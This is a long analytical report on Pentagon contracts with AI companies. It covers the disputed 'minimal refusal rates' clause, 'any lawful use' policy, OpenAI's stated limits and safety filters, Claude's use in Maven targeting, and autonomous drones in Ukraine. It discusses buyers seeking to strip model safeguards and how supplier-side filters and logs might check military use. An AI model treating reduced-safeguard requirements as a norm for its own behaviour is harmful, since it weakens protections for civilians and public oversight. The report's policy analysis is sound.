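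The Freedom of Information Act is also weaker here. A regulation reproduced on FindLaw lets the Pentagon withhold for five years a company's proposal and any business plans or technical information the company marked as confidential. This covers only what companies submit to win an award, so The Intercept could still request the signed agreements.

Congress sees somewhat more, because the Pentagon must report regularly on its use of these agreements. But the GAO found that the Pentagon could not say how many of its prototypes had led to ordinary production contracts. The GAO also examined 18 weapon systems that had begun under other transactions and found plans to move ten of them to ordinary contracts for production. Officials told the auditors that the switch would help them see the contractor's costs and avoid overpaying.

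### What the released pages contain

The Intercept's documents, which run to more than 400 pages, cover the four July 2025 agreements and their later amendments. Biddle found that the companies had sold the Pentagon much more than software. All four accepted an "information sharing" provision, under which the Pentagon can give them test data drawn from military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models and brief it on how those models perform and what later ones may do. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and open sessions.

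All four companies also promised feedback on the Pentagon's frontier AI strategy, and Google's agreement includes helping to "inform" it. Companies that would profit if the Pentagon adopted more AI are therefore advising it on how to do so. Their engineers and policy specialists also join officers in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated crisis. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

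These provisions are better evidence of influence than lists of officials who changed jobs, because they make advising the Pentagon part of the contracted work. They show that the companies had access, but not that any decision changed as a result.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. The reason given in the contracts is that the laboratories know best what is coming and can warn the Pentagon early. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that the forecasts published so far contained little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She saw a conflict of interest in sellers reporting on their own products and wanted independent assessment. The companies' forecasts are still useful, since nobody else can test a model that is still in training, but they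 become dangerous if officials treat them as a substitute for their own tests.

An amendment of 27 February 2026 put OpenAI's models on classified networks and allows the company to place its engineers with the military in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. These engineers can see how officers use the models, so this is one of the few arrangements that could alert a company to misuse. But they need security clearances and can't tell the public what they see.

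Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. Anthropic and OpenAI spoke of firm restrictions on autonomous weapons long after they had agreed to work on "autonomous systems". The suspicion is reasonable, but the wording is weak evidence for it because "autonomous systems" also covers unarmed drones and supply vehicles.

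### What the government blacked out

Later versions of the agreements added new products and services, and the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Because it cited both reasons, readers cannot tell whether publishing a redacted line would have endangered an operation or embarrassed a supplier.

The February amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted entirely. The section may set out who can read the logs, who can suspend the system and what happens after a violation, or it may contain only general statements of intent. The documents that The Intercept has from Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of what those companies agreed, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements in September. Members of Congress with the right clearance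 could ask to read all three documents.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested phrase, "minimal refusal rates", appears in a version of OpenAI's agreement labelled P00003. It is part of the definition of "OpenAI Mission Models", models for national security use that were among the things OpenAI was to deliver. Biddle also obtained a separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

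OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

The government changed its account of whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the pages it received were marked as drafts. When it asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there had been a miscommunication and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.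 Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but it is harder to judge whether OpenAI agreed. The February signature suggests that it did, but a draft and a final version could easily carry the same label, and the Pentagon may have released the wrong file. The Pentagon's denial is also narrower than OpenAI's, since it would be true even if the company had accepted the phrase and a later amendment had replaced it. That later amendment, from 27 February, has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted all its text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, which is a reason to read its framing with some care, though the documents came from the Pentagon.

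The phrase includes no number, so its effect is uncertain too. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank enemy fighters for drone strikes. A model that refused this would be useless for much of an air force's lawful work, so any military customer would want fewer refusals. Khlaaf reads "minimal" as probably meaning few or no safeguards. The published wording calls only for refusals to be rare. A careful buyer could avoid the ambiguity by asking for a low refusal rate on a test set of lawful requests and a high one on a test set of unlawful requests.

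### "Any lawful use"

The request fits a policy that Hegseth had set out a few weeks earlier, in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. He told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and to include standard "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Such a clause lets the government use a product for any purpose the law allows, whatever the supplier's own policy says.

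Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman points out that this applies to the software as well as the contract. A company can give up its contractual right to object and still train its model to refuse certain requests, or run a filter that blocks them. Hegseth's wording can be read as counting those measures as constraints too. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since drafted a similar clause that would bar an AI system from refusing an analysis because of its maker's discretionary policies.

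There is a serious democratic argument for this. Voters can remove a government and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses the people who write a company's usage policy. A commander also can't plan an operation around a system that its supplier might switch off partway through. Even Khlaaf, who criticizes the Pentagon's approach, objects to companies deciding questions of warfare that are the state's responsibility.

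The argument relies on the law, and *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who had studied national security law, found wide gaps in that law. American agencies may not deliberately collect Americans' communications in bulk. But if they tap an undersea cable for foreign messages and also collect those of millions of Americans, they can keep them and later search them for particular people. Agencies can also buy personal data from commercial brokers. AI makes both kinds of data more useful. The post adds that the Pentagon can change many of the rules that bind it, so a use forbidden one month may be lawful the next without a vote in Congress.

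Anthropic refused to accept the wording without explicit bans, and the Pentagon broke with the company. In May, the department announced its classified-network agreements and gave their purpose as "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. That is likely, but nobody has published the agreements' texts.

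### The limits OpenAI says it obtained

Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the Pentagon had already asked OpenAI for "all lawful uses" of the chatbot on a less sensitive system, its GenAI.mil service. The company spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. It then negotiated its agreement for classified networks in only a few days.

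On 28 February OpenAI set out three prohibited uses of its models: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argued that these prohibitions were easier to enforce than the terms in earlier contracts, including Anthropic's. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, so nobody can install one on an autonomous drone. OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around the model, and its own security-cleared staff stay involved.

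The announcement drew a backlash from users and from employees of OpenAI and Google, and on 2 March OpenAI published additional wording. Under this wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", and the ban extends to personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

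The amendment appears to close the data-broker gap, but critics focused on the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign network and the answer includes profiles of 500 Americans, an official could say that nobody intended to watch them. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the word was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies at all, since excluding them would keep the models out of urgent work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

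Tillipman considers the safety stack potentially the best protection in the deal, because a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract claim comes afterwards. But outsiders don't know whether the filter or the contract would prevail if the filter blocked something that the "any lawful use" clause allowed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped the government would tolerate the safety stack because the models were good, and expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. The filter therefore depends on OpenAI staying ahead of its rivals.

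### Company policies before and after

The limits in these contracts are narrower than those the companies once set for themselves.

| Date | Company | Published position |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 2024 | OpenAI | Bans "military and warfare" use |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removes the ban |
| 2025 | Google | Drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons and for certain surveillance |
| February and March 2026 | OpenAI | Bans three uses within its classified Pentagon work |
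| July 2026 | OpenAI | Repeats the three bans as general principles and supports legislation |

Reporters discovered OpenAI's first change by comparing the old and new versions of its rules. The company told The Washington Times (2024) that it wanted to make the rules clearer, at a time when it was working with the Pentagon and there was confusion about whether they allowed this. Google's pledge, made in 2018, the year it gave up Project Maven, covered technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Google dropped the pledge a few months before signing its prototype agreement.

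OpenAI published its latest principles on 8 July 2026, the last day of Hegseth's 180-day period, though the timing may be a coincidence. Under the principles, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategy, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense.

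A ban on directing autonomous weapons is much narrower than a ban on military use. It does not cover a model that analyzes drone footage and recommends a target to an officer, even if the officer approves every recommendation within seconds. A company can rewrite a published policy by itself, as OpenAI did in 2024, but it needs the other party's agreement to change a contract and an act of Congress to change a statute. OpenAI's support for legislation may therefore matter more than the principles, though it has not said which uses it wants Congress to restrict.

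### Can contracts govern military AI?

Tillipman objects that regulation by contract leaves the public out of the negotiations, and that even the company usually can't enforce the terms in time. Suppose OpenAI learned that an agency was using its model to build files on Americans, and believed that the contract forbade it. Under an ordinary contract, a company typically has to keep working while it pursues a claim, and it can usually win only money. Under an other transaction agreement, the law on contract disputes doesn't apply, so the company has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. It could end the agreement, but the agency would already have the files.

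Claude reached classified networks partly through Palantir's software, so some of Anthropic's rights depended on its agreement with Palantir rather than on anything the Pentagon had signed. A company may also be unable to withdraw its model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

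In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces, argues for using procurement to govern military AI. Long before soldiers use a weapon, engineers make many of the choices that determine whether it can be used lawfully, such as its training data, tests and controls for human operators. Changing these later is expensive. Governments have the most leverage before they sign a contract, and general laws rarely cover this much technical detail.

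Allenhöfer proposes dividing a buyer's requirements into two groups. To enter the competition, a product would have to pass specific checks on its compliance with the laws of war. Qualities such as traceability would then earn points. If a ministry gave 20 points out of 100 for complete logs, companies would have a commercial reason to provide them. The contract could also require the supplier to accept a new legal review whenever an update substantially changed the system. If several large buyers did the same, companies would probably build to that standard for all their customers.

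Goussac and Boulanin (2026) hold a more guarded version of this view in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They write that procurement can put a state's commitments into practice, "but only if deliberately structured to do so". They want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing methods, and to keep enough in-house expertise to check suppliers' claims. Even after reviewing public documents and interviewing officials, they found it difficult to establish how states apply their principles when they buy AI in a hurry.

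The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" shows that Allenhöfer is right about the power of procurement, because a customer specified how a model should behave before receiving it. Here the customer asked for fewer limits, and Allenhöfer concedes that responsible suppliers lose out when buyers reward speed. Procurement passes on whatever the buyer wants, so the request also supports Tillipman's view that procurement can't restrain the buyer. Allenhöfer's position is close to Tillipman's, since Allenhöfer also regards legislation as essential and sees procurement partly as a stopgap until it arrives. Publishing the requirements, as Goussac and Boulanin propose, would at least let a legislature see what the military was asking for, which the Pentagon's present agreements don't allow.

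### Drafts, annexes and actual use

It is still unclear from the released documents what the parties finally signed. Besides the doubt over P00003, nobody has published Anthropic's original agreement. Drawing on public and private sources, the commentator Zvi (2026) was confident in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the agreement expressly prohibited mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. Tillipman reports a weaker statement from Anthropic, that its contracts had never included these as use cases. This difference matters because an agency might argue that it can do something the contract does not mention.

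Agreements for classified networks may also have classified annexes. Someone reading the public part of an agreement might not know that an annex exists, or whether it loosens a restriction stated there.

Official databases do not reliably show which contracts exist. In March 2026 Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, described a $3.5 million deal to train staff at the command that runs American military cyber operations. The contract was visible only to people who logged in to a government website. It was worth more than the $2 million that the Pentagon had by then committed under OpenAI's "$200 million" agreement. The deal was active when OpenAI announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies would not use its services. It did not contradict that announcement, because Cyber Command is not formally an intelligence agency, although it has shared a chief with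 the NSA. The same databases also contained two fictitious $1 subcontracts to OpenAI, which a security researcher had inserted to demonstrate a flaw.

Even a complete and genuine contract would cover only one way for the Pentagon to get a product. In 2023, while OpenAI still banned military use of its models, the Pentagon had access to them through Microsoft, according to employees cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic*. Microsoft had a licence to sell the technology through its Azure cloud service, where OpenAI's policies did not apply.

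## Field reports: company systems in military use

Most of what outsiders know about these products in war comes from journalists, think tanks and, in Ukraine, the wreckage of weapons. The four best-documented cases are Palantir's Maven software, the language models used within Maven during the Iran campaign, self-guiding drones over Ukraine, and the Starlink satellite network. They differ in how much anyone has confirmed and in whether the supplier could still intervene once an army was using its product.

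### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. The reporter Katrina Manson interviewed hundreds of people for the fullest account of the project, a book published in 2026. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that the first algorithms reached American special operators in Somalia by the end of 2017. The operators found them useless and disconnected them. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. Even after some tuning, more than half of its detections were wrong. But during one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human analyst had missed.

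Google supplied algorithms for Project Maven, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, also wanted the company to build the map on which officers would see the results. After employee protests in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract, but this had little effect on the Pentagon's use of what Google had already delivered. The algorithms ran in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

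Cukor turned to Palantir for the map. Its prototype beat others, including one from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, and became the Maven Smart System. Manson thinks Cukor always expected Palantir to win, and some colleagues accused him of favouring it. Cukor denies this, never worked for the company, and as far as Manson knows nobody upheld a complaint. In May 2023 the Pentagon published a notice justifying a $13 million purchase without competition (Poulson, 2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). NATO also bought its version without competition, in six months (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). Each sale made the next easier to justify, since part of the system's appeal to NATO was that nine member countries already used it.

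Palantir owns the Maven platform, although taxpayers paid for its development, and licenses it to the US military and its allies (Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Maven holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. If Palantir left, the military would presumably keep its own sensor data, but it would lose the software that connects the different sources. How easily it could move the data depends on licence terms, which are hard to obtain because the Pentagon has for years exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests and classifies its budget.

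*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the military uses the software to find and strike targets. In 2024, the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search video and satellite pictures for objects such as vehicles and mark each one with a yellow box on a shared map. An analyst can check the label. An officer selects the object as a target, and a ranking algorithm lists the aircraft or weapons within reach, with their distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result there. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

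Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves the target. How much thought goes into the approval is less certain. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." After talking to Palantir representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan wrote in *Special Report* that parts of the chain from sensor to weapon can now run automatically once somebody approves the target, and that in trials a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

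Exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide the best public measure of how much labour Maven saves. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the pace of the targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This supports the theory that AI reduces the number of people whose consent a government needs. An exercise is easier than a war, but even if the saving in war were a tenth as large, a small group could now do what used to take a large headquarters.

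In 2022 the same corps used Maven to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, up to 267 on its busiest day. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, lists Iraq, Syria, Yemen and the Red Sea as places where American forces then used it to find their own targets. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS credits Maven with helping and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before, but Manson notes that the number need not be due to AI. Air forces usually prepare the first day's targets well in advance. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so ten teams working without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each.

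### Claude in the Iran campaign

Image recognition finds objects, while the language models added to Maven work mainly with text. They answer questions in ordinary English, summarise documents, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helped to build Maven, told Manson that the language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but no published test supports either figure.

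Palantir chooses which language models its platform offers, and Anthropic's Claude was the only one available in Maven on classified networks. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing how Claude should behave, including that it should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. But Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, noted that Anthropic told TIME its military models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The public document may not describe the model in Maven, so the main known restraint on military use was the contract.

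At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in their strikes on Iran, and CBS News, The Washington Post and NBC News followed with similar accounts. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* shows that the order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so using it in March was allowed, although the headlines made its use in the strikes sound like a breach.

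| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Central Command used a "variety" of AI tools over Iran | Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, on the record |
| Palantir was still using Claude in mid-March | Its chief executive, Alex Karp, on the record |
| Central Command used Claude, inside Maven, in the campaign | Several news organisations, mostly citing unnamed sources |
| Claude helped to identify targets | The Wall Street Journal and others, mostly citing unnamed sources |
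| Claude contributed to a particular strike | Nobody |

Cooper also said that humans always make the final decision, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Independent reports agree closely enough to treat Claude's use in the campaign as established. Its role there is much less clear, because "target identification" could mean anything from proposing a building to summarising a file on one that analysts had already chosen.

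The last row of the table matters because an American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Biddle recounts that Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in that strike, and he said he didn't know. The answer is plausible, because a supplier does not normally see the records of a classified mission. Without those records, Anthropic could not have enforced its own limits unless someone told it they had been crossed. Maven's records might show whether software proposed the school as a target and who approved it, but the Pentagon would have to release them or let a cleared investigator read them.

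### Drones that choose their own targets

In most AI-guided drone attacks in Ukraine, a human pilot still chooses the target on a screen. The software then locks on and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself, so jamming its radio link no longer stops it, as the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* explains. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes this kind of guidance. Vyriy, a large drone manufacturer, began mass-producing drones with it in September 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor (*The Fourth Law*). An autonomous weapon also selects the target, and two reports published in 2026 describe people killed by such weapons.

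The earlier event has the weaker evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test in about mid-2024 near the town of Chasiv Yar, in which ten Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The account comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose industry benefits from a reputation for being first. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially does not field such weapons, although its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has since said the armed forces are testing them in occupied Crimea.

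On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its reasons for calling the drone autonomous. The drone flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could steer them. Investigators also found a Jetson Orin inside, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code listing the objects it could recognise.

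On this account, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left it to find a target there, probably propane tanks. This only narrowly fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, because people had chosen the site. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. The three people appear to have died because the drone flew badly, and nothing suggests that it had selected them.

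The missing antenna alone would prove little, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The target-recognition code is the important evidence, but only Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war, are known to have examined it. They showed reporters two other wrecked drones with the same module, but the article has no picture of the one that killed the civilians. Nvidia, which has no reason to want the connection, confirmed from photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin.

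Russia builds such drones largely from parts that anyone can buy. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same Nvidia module in a model called the V2U, along with an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and many Chinese parts. The developers of the targeting software are unknown. Nvidia denies selling the modules in Russia and says it can't track each one through resellers. A module from a cruise missile had a March 2025 manufacturing date, so at least one reached Russia after Western export bans. Nvidia's dominance of the market for advanced AI chips doesn't give it the power to switch off a module in somebody else's drone.

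### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, became a main means of communication for Ukrainian troops soon after Russia invaded in February 2022, and it carries drone video and orders at the front. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, decides where the terminals connect and can switch off the service.

In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and the boats lost their connection to SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk said that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk's refusal is confirmed, but there is no confirmation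 of the best-known version of the story, in which he shut down a working service during the attack.

In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage in and around the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that troops lost contact. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The evidence that the company limited military uses is firmer, because its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly in February 2023 that it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink.

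Whether Musk refused coverage or removed it made little difference to the boats, but it matters in judging his conduct. A supplier may reasonably decline to join a new attack, but cutting off soldiers who are relying on its service in battle is much harder to defend. In both accounts, a private owner made the decision without a mandate from any legislature. The Pentagon took over some of the responsibility in 2023 by contracting with SpaceX to provide Starlink to Ukraine, but it did not publish the terms.

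### The uneventful cases

Central Command had struck more than 12,000 targets in Iran by early April, Manson told Hendrix. There is no public count of how many of those targets Maven proposed, how many of its proposals officers rejected, or how many strikes hit the wrong target. If Maven proposed all the targets, an error rate of 1% would mean more than 120 mistaken strikes, and a rate of 10% would mean more than 1,200. Everything published about the campaign's speed is consistent with either rate. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) includes AI's performance in battle among the matters still largely hidden from the public.

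Journalists mostly hear about unusual events, such as deaths, quarrels and first uses. They seldom hear about an officer rejecting a system's bad suggestion, or a warning that kept a crew from bombing a house. Supporters of the technology also have incomplete evidence. A Maven team member claimed that AI would have prevented the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. That may be true, but there is no way to check it, and no count of the times when AI made a similar mistake more likely.

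Anonymous sources can be honest but unrepresentative. The people who complained to reporters about losing Claude included staff who liked it and contractors who had to replace it. People who easily found a substitute had less reason to talk to a journalist. Kraus wonders whether even Manson, who did hundreds of interviews, sometimes got a curated view.

### How hard it was to remove Claude

The Pentagon signed other suppliers in about two months but took longer to put their models to work. Claude had been the first AI model on the classified networks, and a Pentagon official conceded in February that its rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

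*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Air Force Times, described the practical obstacles to replacing Claude. A replacement system on military networks needs new security certification. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that this would take 12 to 18 months, two or three times the six months allowed. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, which relied on prompts and automated workflows that people had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some officials went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the change on purpose, and the chief information officer of one federal agency was betting on a settlement before the deadline.

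Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, confirmed on the record that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't simply turn on other models. He wanted to justify signing more suppliers, but the admission also embarrassed his department.

There is less evidence about what happened later. In October Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports of difficulty they cite date from March. By October a judge had overturned the ban, so the original deadline was no longer a test of whether the Pentagon could replace Claude in time. Field reports establish that removing Claude within six months would have been expensive and disruptive, but not that it was impossible.

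The Pentagon's dependence on Claude did not win Anthropic the argument, contrary to what the theory of lock-in might suggest. The Pentagon knew that replacing Claude would be expensive and went ahead anyway. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026) that separating from the company would be painful, and that the department would punish Anthropic for forcing its hand.

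### One Navy command and its cloud

The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, keeps test data, readiness statistics and planning tools for 15 internal users in a system built on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In 2025 it had to move this system to a new contract under which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle can all supply the Pentagon, but it gave the work to Microsoft without competition.

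NAVSEA explained in its *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* that another company would have to rebuild the system "from the ground up" and get it certified again. NAVSEA had asked all four companies, and the other three said they could not support the system in its current configuration or in the time available. Their answer was almost inevitable because the configuration consisted of Microsoft products.

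Officials estimated that moving to another cloud would cost $80 million and take at least 36 months. Microsoft's order was worth about $64.6 million over at most three years, so leaving would have cost about $15 million more than staying even if a rival had run the system for free. The officials had a reason to estimate high, because they needed to justify buying without competition. A free rival would have been cheaper only if their estimate was more than a fifth too high.

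The released copy of NAVSEA's justification blacks out the $80 million estimate. The figure became public because G2 Ops, the small company that had been running the system, protested to the GAO, which printed it in its decision, *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026). The GAO rejected the protest after ruling on G2 Ops's rights under a small-business programme, and it did not test the estimate. G2 Ops also said that Microsoft had refused to renew its licence to resell Azure. The company has since sued, and the Pentagon's inspector general is auditing cloud contracts awarded without competition.

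NAVSEA is one command, and the wider Navy is less dependent on a single supplier than its case suggests. The Department of the Navy has cloud orders with all four companies. But Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026) reports that NAVSEA also gave Amazon a $76 million order without competition. An organisation with several suppliers can still be stuck with a different one for each system.

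### Remedies and what they would cost

Toh and Mullins trace the problem to the late 1970s, when the government began outsourcing more development and losing the staff who could do or judge that work. During the Second World War, by contrast, government planners had set prices and told industry what to make. Toh and Mullins want the state to rebuild its capacity, starting with the systems of data that AI models learn from and turn into intelligence. The government would still buy commercial products, but it could change suppliers without losing the data, and its own experts could check what it bought.

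They accept that this means inefficiency and large costs before any benefit. The government would also have to compete for engineers with companies that pay far more. Public ownership doesn't guarantee a better product. The Johns Hopkins laboratory, a non-profit, had a chance to build Maven's map but lost to Palantir, perhaps because Cukor preferred Palantir and perhaps because Palantir's version was better. The Navy's experience suggests that it also matters which parts the government owns. The government designed and owns NAVSEA's new cloud environment, called Bluewater, yet only Microsoft could move the old system into it without extensive rebuilding.

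A different proposal would keep the models privately owned but make them replaceable. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, worry that a supplier can shape military decisions without giving an order. It can build refusals into a model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it or keep its workings hidden. Officers may also adjust their habits to whatever the model does well.

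One proposal is to put a layer of government-controlled software between the AI models and the officers who use them. Suppose an analyst asks which bridges an enemy column could use. The software records the request and sends it to one or more models. Each must answer in the same format, so that the rest of the system never depends on one supplier's product. The software then checks the answer against the military's own rules and passes doubtful or dangerous cases to a more senior person. No answer can trigger an attack by itself. If a supplier withdraws, the software switches to another model or to a reduced service that officers have planned for.

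Nobody has tested this design in an army. A common format would probably lose some of each model's strengths. Instructions written for one model often work badly with another, which is partly why Palantir's software, which the company calls model-agnostic, still had to be rebuilt without Claude. The military would have to keep at least two models certified and in regular use, and pay for both. NAVSEA is making a modest start by planning to package future software in open, portable containers that can run on any company's cloud, but this won't help with its current system.

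Wei and Shu's design would also give the state control over refusals and limits on use, which are a check on the government. That would have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in the Pentagon's favour. In exchange, the layer would log the model and its version, the prompts, the rules it triggered and every human intervention. Such a log could contain the answer to the question about the school that Amodei couldn't answer. Wei and Shu say little about who outside the chain of command may read it. Unless an inspector or a court can, the design would free the military from its suppliers without making it easier for the public to oversee.

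## Leaks and disclosures: technology companies and intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies leave fewer traces than armies do. An intercepted phone call produces no wreckage, and people rarely learn that an agency has recorded their calls. Most of what the public knows about these agencies' dealings with technology companies comes from insiders who broke secrecy rules and from officials who disclosed information under pressure from a senator or a losing bidder for a contract.

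### Investment

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as a non-profit venture capital firm because much of the software the agency needed was coming from start-ups that had never sold to a government. In-Q-Tel uses public money to buy small stakes in start-ups, rarely large enough to give it control, and usually also pays them to adapt their products for intelligence work. The founders mainly gain an introduction to customers who are otherwise very hard to reach.

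Palantir benefited most from that introduction. In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million in the company in the mid-2000s, much less than Peter Thiel did. CIA analysts tried early versions of the software and told the engineers what to change, and Forbes reported in 2013 that the agency had been Palantir's only customer from 2005 to 2008. Palantir, which later built the Maven Smart System, therefore developed its first product for a single intelligence agency.

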